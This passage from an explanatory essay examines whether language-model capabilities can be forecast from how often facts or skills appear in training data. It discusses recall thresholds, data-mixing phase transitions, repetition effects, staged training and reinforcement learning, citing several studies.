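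Even very large models still do worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic, although the coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated to more than 10^18 parameters for rare trivia questions. The two tests differ, but such estimates depend on the fitted curve and the task.

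Each fact could still have its own sharp threshold. But because the curves are gradual, a forecaster can use a fact's frequency to estimate only the probability of recall at a given scale, not the exact scale at which recall will begin.

### The threshold is not fixed

Merullo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a capability appears after a fixed number of examples. They looked for relations, such as a country and its capital, in which a linear formula maps a model's representation of the first item to its representation of the second. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the formula worked reliably once the two items in each pair had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training.

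But the count was about 4,000 for an OLMo model with one billion parameters, which suggests that the threshold depends on model size. Models can also recall facts without the linear formula. The 7-billion-parameter model named the constellations of stars with 84 percent accuracy when given a few examples, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

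*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that how often a fact appears in training does not always predict whether the model learns it. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. The model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent of the mixture or less. Recall improved steadily above 30 percent, where each biography appeared a few hundred times. At 20 percent, the model recalled almost nothing even after training long enough to see each biography about 3,000 times.

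A count of examples therefore can't predict what this model learns. Gu and colleagues explain the result by limited capacity. A small network lowers its loss most by storing whatever is most useful per unit of capacity, and at a low share of the mixture, the biographies are worth less than patterns in the web text. If the loss on web text falls as N^(−a), one more unit of capacity lowers it by an amount proportional to N^(−(1+a)). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency is above a minimum that shrinks in the same way:

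p_min ∝ N^(−(1+a))

The quanta model gives the same relation when capacity is the limit, with α in place of a. In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues gave 100 groups of biographies different frequencies and recorded the minimum frequency at which models of several sizes reached 80 percent accuracy. This minimum fell as N^(−1.15), while the prediction from the loss curve on web text was N^(−1.28). A fact ten times rarer needed about 7.4 times as many parameters, compared with a predicted 6.0. This is good evidence for the half of the forecasting procedure that deals with parameters.

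The data half of the prediction held up less well. The number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to the rarity of the biographies only while biographies made up more than about 40 percent of the mixture. Below that share, it grew much faster, apparently at least exponentially. The rule that a skill ten times rarer needs ten times as much data therefore seems to hold only for a network with spare capacity.

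Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps when models learned to calculate the slope of a line through two points, so the effect isn't limited to facts. They also warn that tests on small models may be of little use for predicting how larger ones will perform, because a small model below the threshold scores near zero no matter how well larger models will do.

The threshold also depends on what else the network is learning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on invented biographies. The models' loss plateaued before they could recall any individual's details, while they developed attention patterns needed for all the facts. Supplying these patterns from a trained model removed the plateau. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the network could develop the shared patterns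 from those people's biographies. The first facts therefore required more examples than later ones.

Repetition and wording make the count even less certain. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) reports that a small model began to apply a simple rule better than chance after four passes through 400 examples, or ten passes through 200. The total number of presentations was similar in both cases, at 1,600 and 2,000. Repetition can also make up for having fewer parameters. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a study of models that recall web addresses, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that saw each pair of query and address 16 times got 67.4 percent of them right. A model with 14 billion parameters that saw each pair twice got 64.3 percent.

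With the extra repetitions, the smaller model's accuracy on new queries fell from 17.9 to 14.5 percent. Likewise, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models could use a fact more flexibly after training on varied examples of it than on repetitions of the same sentence. A forecaster would have to decide what counts as an example, and what the model should be able to do with the fact.

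### Training outside the theory's scope

The procedure assumes that a network learns by predicting text from one fixed distribution. Developers now often change the distribution during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes three stages for the open model OLMo 3, aimed at language, reasoning and long contexts. A skill's frequency p can differ between stages, so no single value describes the whole run.

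Developers can also deliberately raise the frequency of a skill, as Wang and colleagues did when they favoured text that a model was about to learn. Gu and colleagues found that discarding data can also help. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up as much as 30 percent of its training mixture. When the researchers kept only about half of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, the model's accuracy rose to nearly 40 percent, an improvement that a forecast based on the original text would have missed.

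Reinforcement learning departs further from the theory. The model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. How often the model practises a skill depends on which tasks the developers choose and what it can already do. The skill's frequency in ordinary text could still affect how well the model performs when reinforcement learning begins, but the quantization model has no formula for how performance changes after that.

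Tools can remove the need for a model to learn a fact. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, especially rare ones. Reinforcement learning, tool use and deliberately chosen data now drive much of the progress in AI, so even an accurate forecast from pretraining frequencies would cover only part of what a finished system can do.

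Nobody seems to have used skill frequencies to forecast a new capability of a language model and then scored the forecast. Gu and colleagues came closest. They used a separate loss curve to predict how the minimum frequency would change with model size, but they tested invented facts at frequencies they had set. A fuller test could use an open model family with public training text. Researchers would measure τ and c on small models, publish the scale at which a larger model should learn each skill on a list, and then train that model. Counting how often facts appear in training text is already practical. Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in roughly a day, using 900 processors.
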